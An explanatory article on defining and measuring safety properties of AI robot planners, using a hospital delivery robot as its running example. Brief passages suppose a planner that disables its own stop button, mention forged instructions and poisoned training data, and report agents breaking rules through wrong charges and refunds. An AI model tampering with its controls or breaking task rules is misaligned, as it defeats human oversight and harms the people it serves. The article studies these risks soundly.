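# Safety properties of AI planning systems: how reliability, controllability, explainability, auditability and attack resistance are defined and measured

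## What is an AI planning system for a robot?

An AI planning system, or planner, is software that turns a goal and a description of the situation into a sequence of actions, called a plan. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed an early planner, STRIPS, at SRI International in 1971, and most planning languages in use today still build on its way of describing actions. A robot that follows a bad plan can injure people, so engineers, standards bodies and regulators ask that its planner be reliable, controllable, explainable, auditable and resistant to attack. Some kinds of planner are much easier to check for these properties than others.

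### Where the planner sits

Perception software turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as where the robot is, which doors are open and what lies on the counter. The planner uses that description and the goal to produce actions at about the level of "go to the pharmacy". The motion controller, which is low-level software, then turns each planned action into movement by working out wheel speeds and joint angles. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, places perception, planning and control in one layer of a robot's architecture. The sensors, the motors and the software that passes messages between parts are below that layer, and the cloud services that train and update the models are above it.

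Engineers choose where planning stops and motion control begins. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes planners that were given a short list of skills, including MoveToObject, OpenObject and PickupObject. Each skill is a separate program that moves the robot, and the planner doesn't depend on how that program works. Engineers can therefore replace the grasping software without changing the planner. However, the robot can still drop a tray while following a sound plan, because the plan tells it to pick up the tray but doesn't specify how to grip it.

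### A plan, step by step

Take a hospital robot with one arm. A nurse tells it to take a medicine tray from the pharmacy to a ward. The robot is at its charging dock, a corridor leads from the pharmacy to the ward, and the ward door is shut, though the robot can open it by radio. A planner needs these facts in a form it can compute with. The usual one is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998, mainly for a competition between planners. In PDDL an engineer describes each kind of action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can do it, and its effects, the facts that it makes true or false. Moving looks like this:

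```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from)
                     (way-open ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to)
               (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

The words that begin with a question mark are blanks for the planner to fill. If the planner fills them with the dock and the pharmacy, it can use the action only when the robot is at the dock and the way to the pharmacy is open. After the action, the robot is at the pharmacy and no longer at the dock.

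In symbols, let $s$ be the set of facts that are true now, $\text{pre}(a)$ the preconditions of an action $a$, and $\text{add}(a)$ and $\text{del}(a)$ the facts that it makes true and false. The robot can perform $a$ when $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the new set of facts is

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

A plan is feasible if every action's preconditions hold when that action starts and the goal holds after the last one. For the hospital robot, the goal is a single fact, that the tray is at the ward, and a plan of six actions achieves it.

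| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move from dock to pharmacy | Robot at dock; way open | Robot at pharmacy, not at dock |
| 2 | Pick up tray | Robot and tray at pharmacy; hand empty | Robot holding tray; tray off the counter; hand full |
| 3 | Move from pharmacy to corridor | Robot at pharmacy; way open | Robot in corridor, not at pharmacy |
| 4 | Open ward door | Robot in corridor | Way open from corridor to ward |
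| 5 | Move from corridor to ward | Robot in corridor; way open | Robot at ward, not in corridor |
| 6 | Put down tray | Robot at ward, holding tray | Tray at ward; hand empty |

Anyone can check this by hand. Without step 4, step 5 is impossible because the way to the ward is never open. Nothing in the table refers to people, including the two preconditions the engineer wrote for the move action, so the plan is just as feasible when a patient with a walking frame is standing just behind the ward door. A feasible plan can therefore be dangerous, and researchers have built separate benchmarks for the safety of plans.

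### Three kinds of planner

A symbolic planner searches over actions like these. It starts from the initial facts, lists the actions whose preconditions hold, computes the facts that each would produce, and repeats the process from those new facts until it reaches the goal. At the dock the hospital robot has one possible action. At the pharmacy it has three: go back, go on to the corridor, or pick up the tray. The possibilities multiply very fast with more rooms, trays and doors, so good symbolic planners estimate which branches are nearer the goal and try those first. The engineer has to write everything down, but the resulting plan is certain to be feasible according to the description. That guarantee depends on the description, and Byrd and colleagues point out that complex or unfamiliar surroundings often can't be described completely. The hospital robot would surely face this problem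 in a corridor at visiting time, which is both complex and unfamiliar.

A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write the plan. The engineer puts the goal, the available skills and the objects into the prompt, and the model produces the steps as text. Nobody has to spell out every precondition, and the model can handle an instruction like "the lady by the window needs her tablets", which a symbolic planner cannot use until someone translates it. But the model lacks a symbolic planner's guarantee, so it may write a step that the robot cannot perform or miss a plan that exists. Text alone also leaves out visual information about the room. *ProAct-VLM* (2026), which proposes replanning from live camera images, supports using vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as words, because a plan that misses a visual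 cue can be ineffective or unsafe.

Recent language models can rival the best symbolic planners on some planning tasks, although much of the older literature says they cannot plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several generations of language models on 360 newly generated PDDL tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best symbolic planner solved 234, with 30 minutes for each task. When the researchers replaced meaningful names such as "truck" and "drive" with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. These results do not show that the models would plan as well for a robot, because each model received a complete and correct description of its task, and a checking program rejected faulty plans. A hospital robot has cameras instead of a complete description, and it needs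 its own checker. The language models also used orders of magnitude more energy than the symbolic planners.

A vision-language-action model goes from images and an instruction straight to movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \quad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}], \quad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the robot's own joint positions and similar readings, and $A_t$ for a chunk of the next $H$ motor commands. The model outputs one chunk, the robot moves, and the model computes another from fresh images. In the simplest design, a single network, there is no separate plan to inspect: "open the ward door" appears nowhere, even if the robot does open the door. The model that Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household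 Tasks*, entered in a simulated household robotics contest outputs 30 commands at a time, each made of 21 numbers for the base, torso, arms and grippers. The nearest thing to a plan among its outputs is a label for the current stage of the task, out of two to nine stages per task.

Other designs produce an intermediate output that a person can read. In what Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical models, one model produces an intermediate goal, such as a subtask in words or a path for the hand, and a separately trained model turns it into motor commands. Some single networks also write a subtask in text before they output any movement. Whether a person can read a plan before the robot moves therefore depends on the model, and cannot be determined from the term "vision-language-action" on a data sheet.

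Engineers also combine these kinds of planner. In one combination, a vision-language model only judges which facts are true in the picture, such as whether a door is open, and a symbolic planner writes the plan. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) distinguishes this from letting the model write the plan. Byrd and colleagues had a language model translate the request into a PDDL goal. A symbolic planner then searched for a plan where it could, and the language model proposed actions where it could not, with the written preconditions used to block impossible proposals. On ten tasks with a real four-legged robot, this hybrid succeeded every time, compared with 50% for the language model alone and 30% for the symbolic planner alone. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the hybrid's advantage makes sense because each part covers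 a known weakness of the other.

Larchenko's team split 100 simulated household tasks between a learned model and GPT-6 Astra, a language model that used tools to observe and to move the robot. The learned model averaged 0.392 over all 100 tasks, where 1 means that every goal condition holds at the end. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.639 on the 14 tasks assigned to it, compared with 0.108 for the learned model on the same tasks. The team had chosen those 14 because the language model did better on them in trials, so the gap doesn't show how the two models would compare on the other 86.

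### Fault, error, failure and hazard

Dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably trust a system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, although people may use "error" and "fault" interchangeably when the tray ends up in the wrong place. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

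Suppose a technician updating the hospital robot's map swaps the entries for Ward 3 and Ward 4. The swapped entries are a fault, which stays dormant as long as all orders are for other wards. An order for Ward 3 activates the fault, and the planner's description then contains a wrong location, which is an error. The robot can still avoid a failure if it scans a sign at the ward door and corrects the location. Otherwise, the failure occurs when it puts the tray down in Ward 4.

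The failure of one component is a fault for the next. If perception software reports a shut door as open, it has failed. For the planner, the false report is an external fault. It puts a false fact into the planner's description, so the resulting plan lacks step 4 and the robot drives up to a closed door. If a bumper sensor stops the robot and the planner starts again with the correct fact, the delivery is a few seconds late and the nurse may never notice.

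Software can also fail while following its specification. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so if a service matches the written specification but its users cannot accept it, the fault lies in the specification. The move action above has such a fault because it lacks a precondition about people. An engineer who finds the fault can add the precondition. A vision-language-action model has no written preconditions to correct. The cause of a collision may lie somewhere in thousands of hours of training data, and investigators may only be able to hypothesize what it was, which the definition permits.

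"Hazard" is a term from safety engineering. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. The moving robot and a tray of medicines are both hazards, even when nothing is faulty. A patient who steps into the robot's path is in what the guide calls a hazardous situation. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Hazards and failures can therefore occur separately. A robot that never leaves its dock has failed but will not run anyone over, although delivering medicine late can also cause harm.

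### How a planner's mistake differs from a chatbot's

A robot's plan goes to its motors, whereas a chatbot's wrong ward number has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the closed loop between the robot and its surroundings, in which physical dynamics can amplify a mistake before anything corrects it. They add that physical actions are typically irreversible. If the robot tips the tray in the corridor, the planner can plan again, but the new plan has to start with tablets on the floor, and none of the actions listed in the table puts them back.

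The difference is one of degree, since people do follow bad advice from chatbots, and a language model with access to a computer can permanently delete files. Robots are more distinctive in how much their safety depends on their physical surroundings. Feng and colleagues observe that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action, so a filter that checks only text will miss it. For example, "Put down the tray at the ward" is harmless when the robot sets the tray on the nurses' desk, but can be dangerous when the robot sets it within reach of a confused patient.

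The room also changes while the robot is on its way. Basic PDDL assumes that the planner has every fact and that only the robot's own actions change anything. Neither assumption holds on a ward. The desk may have been clear when the planner produced its six steps, but by step 6 somebody may have left a cup of hot tea where the tray should go.

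## How do the five properties differ?

Standards bodies define reliability, controllability, explainability, auditability and attack resistance in different documents and sometimes under different names. A supplier can therefore truthfully call a hospital robot "robust" or "explainable" and mean something the hospital did not ask for. Three schemes cover most of these definitions. ISO and IEC publish an AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and several standards that build on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. An international group of researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 drew up ten principles for AI agents that plan and act with little supervision. Most of the group's examples are software agents,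 but the principles also fit a robot's planner.

### The short definitions

Reliability means doing what is required, consistently, under stated conditions and for a stated time or number of tasks. The ISO/IEC vocabulary, as the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes it, defines it only as "consistent intended behaviour and results". NIST uses a longer ISO/IEC definition from another document, which adds the absence of failure, a time interval and given conditions. These additions give a buyer more information. A delivery robot that makes ten good deliveries on a quiet Sunday has produced consistent results, but a supplier claiming reliability under NIST's definition must also state how long the robot ran and in what kind of corridor. The Bureau of Indian Standards uses a separate term, "reliability level", for failure-free operation over a specified period.

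Robustness means maintaining performance under abnormal conditions, such as a dirty camera lens. NIST groups it with reliability under the heading "valid and reliable".

Controllability is the property that lets an operator intervene in the system's functioning. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) takes this definition from ISO/IEC's vocabulary (2022) and adds two conditions for achieving it. The system must be able to show the operator its state, and to change that state by accepting and carrying out the operator's instructions. Control always comes from outside the system, and the vocabulary reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A robot that works under a nurse's control is therefore "heteronomous" in this vocabulary, even if she rarely has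 to intervene.

Explainability lets people understand why the system chose a plan. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, borrows an ISO definition, under which an explainable system can express the important factors behind its results in a form that people can follow. The explanation should say why the system made its choice, but it doesn't have to show that the choice was the best one. NIST instead uses transparency for what happened, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. A supplier that follows NIST could call a planner explainable after documenting how its neural network turns images into commands, and the nurse would still not know why the tray went to Ward 4. The Singapore group uses "legibility" for presenting an agent's planning and choices in terms that its users and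 anyone else it affects can understand.

Auditability is the ability of an authorised party to reconstruct and verify what the system did from trustworthy records. This wording follows the Singapore group, which wants reconstruction to be possible both while the agent is working and afterwards. The group defines attack resistance, which it calls adversarial resilience, as the capacity to withstand, detect and recover from deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. NIST's term "secure" has a similar meaning but also includes the confidentiality of data.

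Safety, the absence of unacceptable harm, is separate from the five properties. A hospital wants these properties largely for the sake of safety, so people easily take one of them as proof that a system is safe.

### One property without another

Reliability is measured against a written requirement, so a reliable robot can still be unsafe. Suppose the robot delivers the tray every time but always leaves it on a bedside table, where a confused patient can reach the tablets. If the hospital requires only that the tray get to the ward, the robot is perfectly reliable, even though every delivery is unsafe. If the hospital also requires the tray to be left out of patients' reach, the same behaviour has a reliability of zero.

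The robot that never leaves its dock is harmless in the corridors and perfectly consistent, but it is unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics, one of which measures whether an agent gets the same outcome on repeated attempts at a task. The motionless robot would get a perfect score on that metric because it fails every time. It is not reliable under the ISO/IEC definition, which requires behaviour to be intended as well as consistent.

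The same robot could have a working stop button but run on a single-network vision-language-action model, which produces motor commands without a readable plan. A nurse who saw it heading for a patient could stop it, so it would be controllable to that extent, but she could not find out why it took that path. ISO/IEC regards controllability as important for such systems, whose techniques cannot provide full explainability. The button only partly compensates, because the nurse has to notice the danger first, and without a readable plan she gets no warning before the robot moves.

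The button also doesn't meet both of ISO/IEC's conditions if the robot gives no sign of its state. A robot standing still in a corridor may be waiting for a door, lost, or about to reverse. ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe, so a robot whose state nobody can determine is in an unsafe state even when it's standing still.

The same opaque robot could keep complete logs. If a protected file holds every camera image and motor command with timestamps, investigators can reconstruct a collision to a fraction of a second and verify that nobody altered the file. They would know what the robot did but not why. In its guidance, the Singapore group partly addresses this problem by asking developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans the agent rejected, along with its actions. A language model that plans in text can supply such traces, but the robot's single network has none to log.

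A planner can also give fluent reasons without keeping protected records. A hospital planner might print "I put the tray on the bedside table because there was a cup of tea on the desk", but an investigator can't rely on that record if anyone with a password can edit it afterwards. Fluent reasons don't make a planner explainable either. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers robots and power grids among other systems, distinguishes stories that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that give testable evidence of why the agent acted. The sentence about the tea counts as an explanation only if the planner would have made a different plan had the desk been clear.

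Finally, a robot may cope with sensor noise and still obey a forged instruction. Noise is random, so the perception software can compare many camera frames and discard the odd one out. A forged message that orders the tray to Ward 4 looks like a genuine order, so a planner that carries out genuine orders well will carry out this one too. The robot needs a way to check who sent the message, and practice with noisy sensors won't provide that.

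### Where the schemes disagree

The cases alone don't settle how the five properties differ, because sources draw the boundaries in different places. The ISO/IEC column below relies on the controllability specification and on ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), which sorts the qualities of an AI product into characteristics and sub-characteristics. It also uses the draft second edition, *Quality models for AI systems*, from the European standards body CEN. ISO and CEN put the draft to a parallel vote that closed in March 2026.

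| Question | ISO/IEC | NIST | Singapore group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is safety part of reliability? | No: separate characteristics in the draft | No: separate characteristics | Neither has its own principle |
| Does robustness include attacks? | Yes | Attacks come mainly under security | Attacks have their own principle |
| Is controllability about the interface or the function? | Both, in different documents | Not on the list; human intervention comes under safety | The function, including protection from tampering |
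| Which word answers "why"? | Explainability | Interpretability | Legibility |
| Is auditability a property in its own right? | Not listed; the draft has accountability, under security | Not listed; accountability and transparency share a heading | Yes |

### Safety and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues make safety one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and concluded that every field where failures can kill ties reliability to the severity of a failure's consequences. They define safety narrowly, as how often an agent violates predefined constraints during its tasks and how severe the violations are.

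Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless keep safety out of the overall score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions. Their safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. A robot that behaves well on 99 deliveries out of 100 and does the worst grade of harm on the remaining one would score 0.99. Including that figure in the average would make a dangerous robot look better, so they treat safety as a hard constraint.

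In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A single component can be reliable, but safety is a property of the whole system, including the people in it. Accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as their designers required. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, as expected. Although no part had broken, the software most probably took those signals for touchdown, as it was designed to, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

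The hospital robot could cause an accident in the same way. The arm puts the tray exactly where the planner specifies, and the planner chooses the nearest clear surface, as its engineer intended, but a nurse has moved a confused patient's chair next to that surface. No component failed, so better components would not help. A standard for road vehicles, Safety of the Intended Functionality, covers hazards of this type. Al-Refai and colleagues draw on it when they list safety separately from reliability, and note that hazards come from gaps in the specification as well as from broken parts.

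Engineers can partly answer Leveson by writing safety into the requirement, as with "out of patients' reach", so that an unsafe delivery also counts as an unreliable one. This works only for hazards that somebody thought of, though. Nobody will think of them all on a busy ward, and a test against the written requirement won't record the ones left out. Safety does sometimes depend on reliability. An emergency brake has to work nearly every time, and the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is a reliability figure with a safety purpose. These examples are reasons to require particular parts to be reliable, but they don't refute Leveson's main point.

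The choice changes what a test counts as a failure. Suppose the robot attempts 100 deliveries, gets stuck harmlessly on two, and leaves 15 of the other 98 trays within a patient's reach. A test that only checks whether the tray reached the ward counts two failures, while a safety test counts 15. A combined test counts 17, but that total doesn't show the hospital how often the robot just got stuck and how often it gave a patient access to someone else's medicine.

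### Robustness and attacks

ISO/IEC defines robustness as the degree to which a system stays functionally correct "under any circumstances", and lists adversarial inputs and external interference among those circumstances. Al-Refai and colleagues also include adversarial inputs in robustness, although they have a separate dimension for privacy and security. Rabanser and colleagues evaluate only natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks.

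NIST only partly separates robustness from security. Its definition of robustness refers to "a variety of circumstances", and it discusses doctored inputs and poisoned training data under security. But it also describes resilience as related to robustness and as covering adversarial use, so an attack on the robot's camera could fall under either heading.

A single robustness figure that combines attacks with ordinary difficulties is hard to interpret because it depends on how many of each the test includes. For example, a robot might complete 891 of 900 deliveries with poor light and dirty lenses, and resist forged instructions in 20 of another 100. A tester would report 99% without the attacks and 91.1% with them. If the test had 500 deliveries of each kind, the same robot with the same success rates would score 59.5%.

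The tester has no sound way to choose the mix of accidental faults and attacks. Hospital staff can count how often lenses get dirty, but attacks don't occur at a steady rate, and an attacker who finds a forged message that works can send it every day. Reporting separate figures for faults and attacks avoids this problem. A buyer who sees "robust" on a data sheet should ask whether the supplier tested any attacks, because Rabanser and colleagues' usage of the term doesn't require it.

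### The button and what it does

The 2023 quality model from ISO/IEC places "user controllability" under usability, alongside such matters as how easily people can operate a product. In its controllability specification, published a year later, the same committee writes that the quality model emphasises the interface through which an operator exercises control, whereas the specification is more about the functions that make control possible.

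The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the quality model has a second term, "intervenability", which is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. It depends on observing the system's state and moving it from an unsafe state to a safe one. ISO/IEC describes intervenability as more fundamental than operability, which emphasises the user interface. In the draft second edition, CEN lists user controllability under "interaction capability" and intervenability under security, so a supplier could test one and overlook the other.

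A robot's stop interface and its stop function need different tests. To test the interface, a tester might ask nurses who have never seen the robot to stop it, and time them. To test the function, the tester sends the stop signal while the robot is doing something awkward, such as holding a tray over a bed, and checks where it ends up. Both tests are needed because a large red button could pass the first without being connected to anything, and a faultless stop function could pass the second even if only an engineer with a laptop could reach it, which would be no use to the patient. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a robot that obeys the operator can create a new hazard by halting in front of a fire exit.

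The documents also differ on timing. The quality model requires timely intervention, but the specification's one-sentence definition of controllability does not mention time. A robot moving at one metre per second that takes three seconds to respond travels three metres after the nurse presses the button. A tester using only the specification's definition would have no reason to fail this robot, because it does let an operator intervene.

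The Singapore group's requirements are stricter in other ways. Its principle of interruptibility requires that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent be unable to tamper with these controls. A planner that could disable its own stop button would fail this test even if it had never done so. Reversal is a reasonable requirement for a software agent that has edited a file, but it is much harder to meet for a robot that has spilled a tray of tablets. NIST does not include controllability in its list of characteristics, but it mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system as one of several practical approaches to safety. A hospital that works down NIST's list might therefore never test the stop button separately.

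### Records and responsibility

NIST has no heading for auditability. It asks for accountability, which it says presupposes transparency, and notes that explainable systems are easier to document and audit. CEN lists accountability and non-repudiation, which means that nobody can later deny an action, as parts of security. Al-Refai and colleagues treat accountability and auditability as one dimension, which covers reconstructing events and assigning responsibility for them. They ask for tamper-evident logs and clear boundaries of responsibility throughout the system's life.

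The Singapore group treats auditability as a separate principle from legibility because people may be able to reconstruct an action without understanding it, as with the robot whose complete logs didn't include its reasons. Another of the group's principles, traceable identity, covers establishing which agent acted and on whose authority.

Auditability should also be separated from accountability. Auditability depends mainly on the robot's records, which an engineer can inspect, whereas accountability depends on contracts, job descriptions and law. If a manufacturer promised to compensate every injured patient but supplied a robot that kept no logs, it would be accountable for each accident, but nobody could find the cause or prevent the next one.

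Suppose the log records the technician's swap of the entries for Ward 3 and Ward 4, the minute it happened and every delivery that followed, but three technicians share one login. An auditor who tests only whether the robot's actions can be reconstructed from the records would pass the system. The system would fail under Al-Refai and colleagues' combined dimension, because the hospital cannot attribute the mistake to anyone. Fixing this requires a separate login for each technician and a written rule about who approves changes to the map, but no change to the planner.

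## When is a planner reliable, and how many trials show it?

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what is required for a stated time under stated conditions. For the hospital robot, a complete reliability claim might be that it has a 95% chance of finishing all ten of a day's deliveries, each to the right ward within 15 minutes, in the corridors of one named building.

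Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this approach to AI and also ask for documented evidence. They count an unauthorised action as a failure even when the result is right, and they consider an agent reliable if it detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person. By that standard, a robot that stops at an unfamiliar door and calls a nurse is reliable, although a simple count of delivered trays would record a failure. The hospital has to state in writing, before any test, whether such a call counts as a failure. It should also limit the number of calls, because otherwise a robot could pass every trial by calling a nurse at every door.

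### How failures compound

A supplier may quote the success rate for a single task, but a hospital needs the robot to complete every delivery in a day. If the tasks are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, and each succeeds with probability $p$, then the probability of $k$ successes in a row is $p^k$. At 96% per delivery, a robot that makes ten deliveries a day completes them all with probability $0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$, so about one day in three includes a failed delivery. A 95% chance of a day without a failure requires a success rate of about 99.5% per delivery.

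The same multiplication applies to the steps within a plan. If each of the six steps in the tray delivery worked 96% of the time, and the robot could not correct a failed step, the whole plan would work 78% of the time. If the robot noticed every failed step and tried it once more, with the same odds, it would complete 99% of its six-step plans. But some failures, such as dropping the tray, may not allow a second try.

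An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose the hospital has 100 delivery routes. Robot A fails 4% of the time on every route, while Robot B always succeeds on 96 routes and always fails on the other four, perhaps because they include a ramp. Both average 96%. If each robot repeats one randomly chosen route ten times, A has a 66% chance of making no mistakes and B has a 96% chance. The hospital can also avoid all of B's failures by giving those four routes to a porter, but this wouldn't work for A, which can fail on any route.

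Testers of software agents capture this difference with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. An agent with a 60% chance on every attempt has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that works may care only about pass@k. Pass^k is the relevant measure for the robot because patients receive every delivery, including the bad ones.

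Dependence also matters if the hospital adds a second planner to check the first one's plans. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the two planners' error rates, because agents that run on the same model tend to fail together. If each planner overlooked 4% of faulty plans, multiplying would suggest that both overlook only 0.16%, which is correct only if they fail independently. A checker built on a different model, or on written rules, is more likely to do so.

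### Measuring more than the success rate

Rabanser and colleagues propose measures of consistency, robustness and predictability that separate an agent's reliability from its average success rate. For consistency, they run each of $T$ tasks several times, record the share of successes on each one as $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_T$, and compute outcome consistency as

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}.$$

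A robot that succeeds on 9 of 10 runs of a task scores $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ on it. One that succeeds on 5 of 10 scores 0, because its next result can't be predicted, and one that fails every time scores 1. The score falls steeply near the top, so a single failure in ten lowers it by more than a third.

The score also depends on the number of runs. A planner whose true success rate is 50% should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes split very unevenly. With one run per task, every planner scores 1. A supplier therefore has to report the number of runs along with the consistency score.

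Byrd and colleagues showed that a planner can become less consistent as it succeeds more often. They ran each of ten simulated household tasks ten times. A small language model, Llama 3B, succeeded on 3% of runs when it planned alone, and its results hardly varied because it nearly always failed. With a symbolic planner and precondition checks added, it succeeded on 32%, but results on the same task varied much more. For the stronger GPT-4o, the same additions raised success from 60% to 100% and removed the variation in outcomes.

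Rabanser's team also measures whether an agent takes the same kinds of action from run to run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its running time and cost vary. A robot that takes a different corridor to the ward each day loses points even if it delivers every tray. The deduction makes sense if the hospital wants staff to know where the robot will be, but not if the robot is avoiding a crowded corridor.

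Robustness is a ratio. The tester measures accuracy under normal conditions, $\text{Acc}_0$, and again with faults, and computes

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right).$$

The same formula applies to reworded instructions and to changes in the surroundings. A robot whose accuracy drops from 90% to 72% when its network connection is poor scores 0.8. Another robot with 50% accuracy on both good and poor connections scores a perfect 1, although it delivers fewer trays than the first robot does on a poor connection. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the two accuracies used to calculate it.

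Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. If $c_i$ is the confidence on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Brier score in Rabanser's version is

$$P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{(c_1 - y_1)^2 + (c_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (c_T - y_T)^2}{T}.$$

Suppose a planner gives 90% confidence for each of ten deliveries and nine succeed. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence equals its success rate, and it scores 0.91. But the nurse can't tell which delivery is likely to fail. If the planner gave 95% for the nine successes and 20% for the failure, it would score 0.99, and she could carry the tray rated 20% herself. Discrimination is the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures. The agents in Rabanser's experiments rated their confidence after finishing a task, which helps someone who can check a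 document before sending it. A nurse would need the rating before the robot set off.

The safety score, which the team keeps out of its overall reliability score, is

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}),$$

where $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is one minus the average severity of the violations. Severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high. If a robot left 15 trays out of 100 within a patient's reach and each violation had medium severity, its safety score would be $1 - 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.925$. That number looks comfortable for a robot that exposes a patient to the wrong medicine about once in seven deliveries, and researchers have built more direct tests for the safety of physical plans.

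### Fifteen models on software tasks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. All the tasks were in software. The 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team based its results on the 26 verified ones.

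Each model attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions in five ways, renamed and reformatted the tools and data, and injected faults such as failed logins and tool errors with a probability of 0.2. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

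Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, and much less than accuracy did. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

| Measure | Result across model generations |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness to faults and changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | Very uneven, with modest gains in the newest models |
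| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
| Rule-breaking | Much less frequent in the newest models |

The models handled broken tools well but could still fail when a request was reworded. They also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. The most common rule violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

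Correcting the benchmark also changed the results. Almost all the agents scored better for predictability and safety on the 26 verified tasks than on the full 50. An agent that solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A robot test with a faulty rule for scoring deliveries would have the same problem.

These results are weak evidence of how reliable the same models would be in a robot. The near-perfect robustness to faults probably transfers least, because a software agent can repeat a request that timed out, but a robot can't repeat a delivery after dropping the tablets. The weakness with reworded instructions may carry over more easily, since a language-model planner in a robot would also receive a nurse's request as words. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which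 researchers have since used to control robots. The team adds that a temperature of zero may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Objections and replies

Rabanser's team anticipates two objections and answers them. One is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. The team accepts this only for a model that is always right, which would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim full confidence. But the models it tested are far from perfect, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same average accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Robots A and B do.

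The other objection is that more consistency isn't always better. Somebody who wants ideas for a poster doesn't want the same five every time. The team replies that users can weight the measures or leave some out. This is sensible for a user choosing a tool, but it makes the overall score less useful for comparing suppliers, since each could choose the weights that favour its own product.

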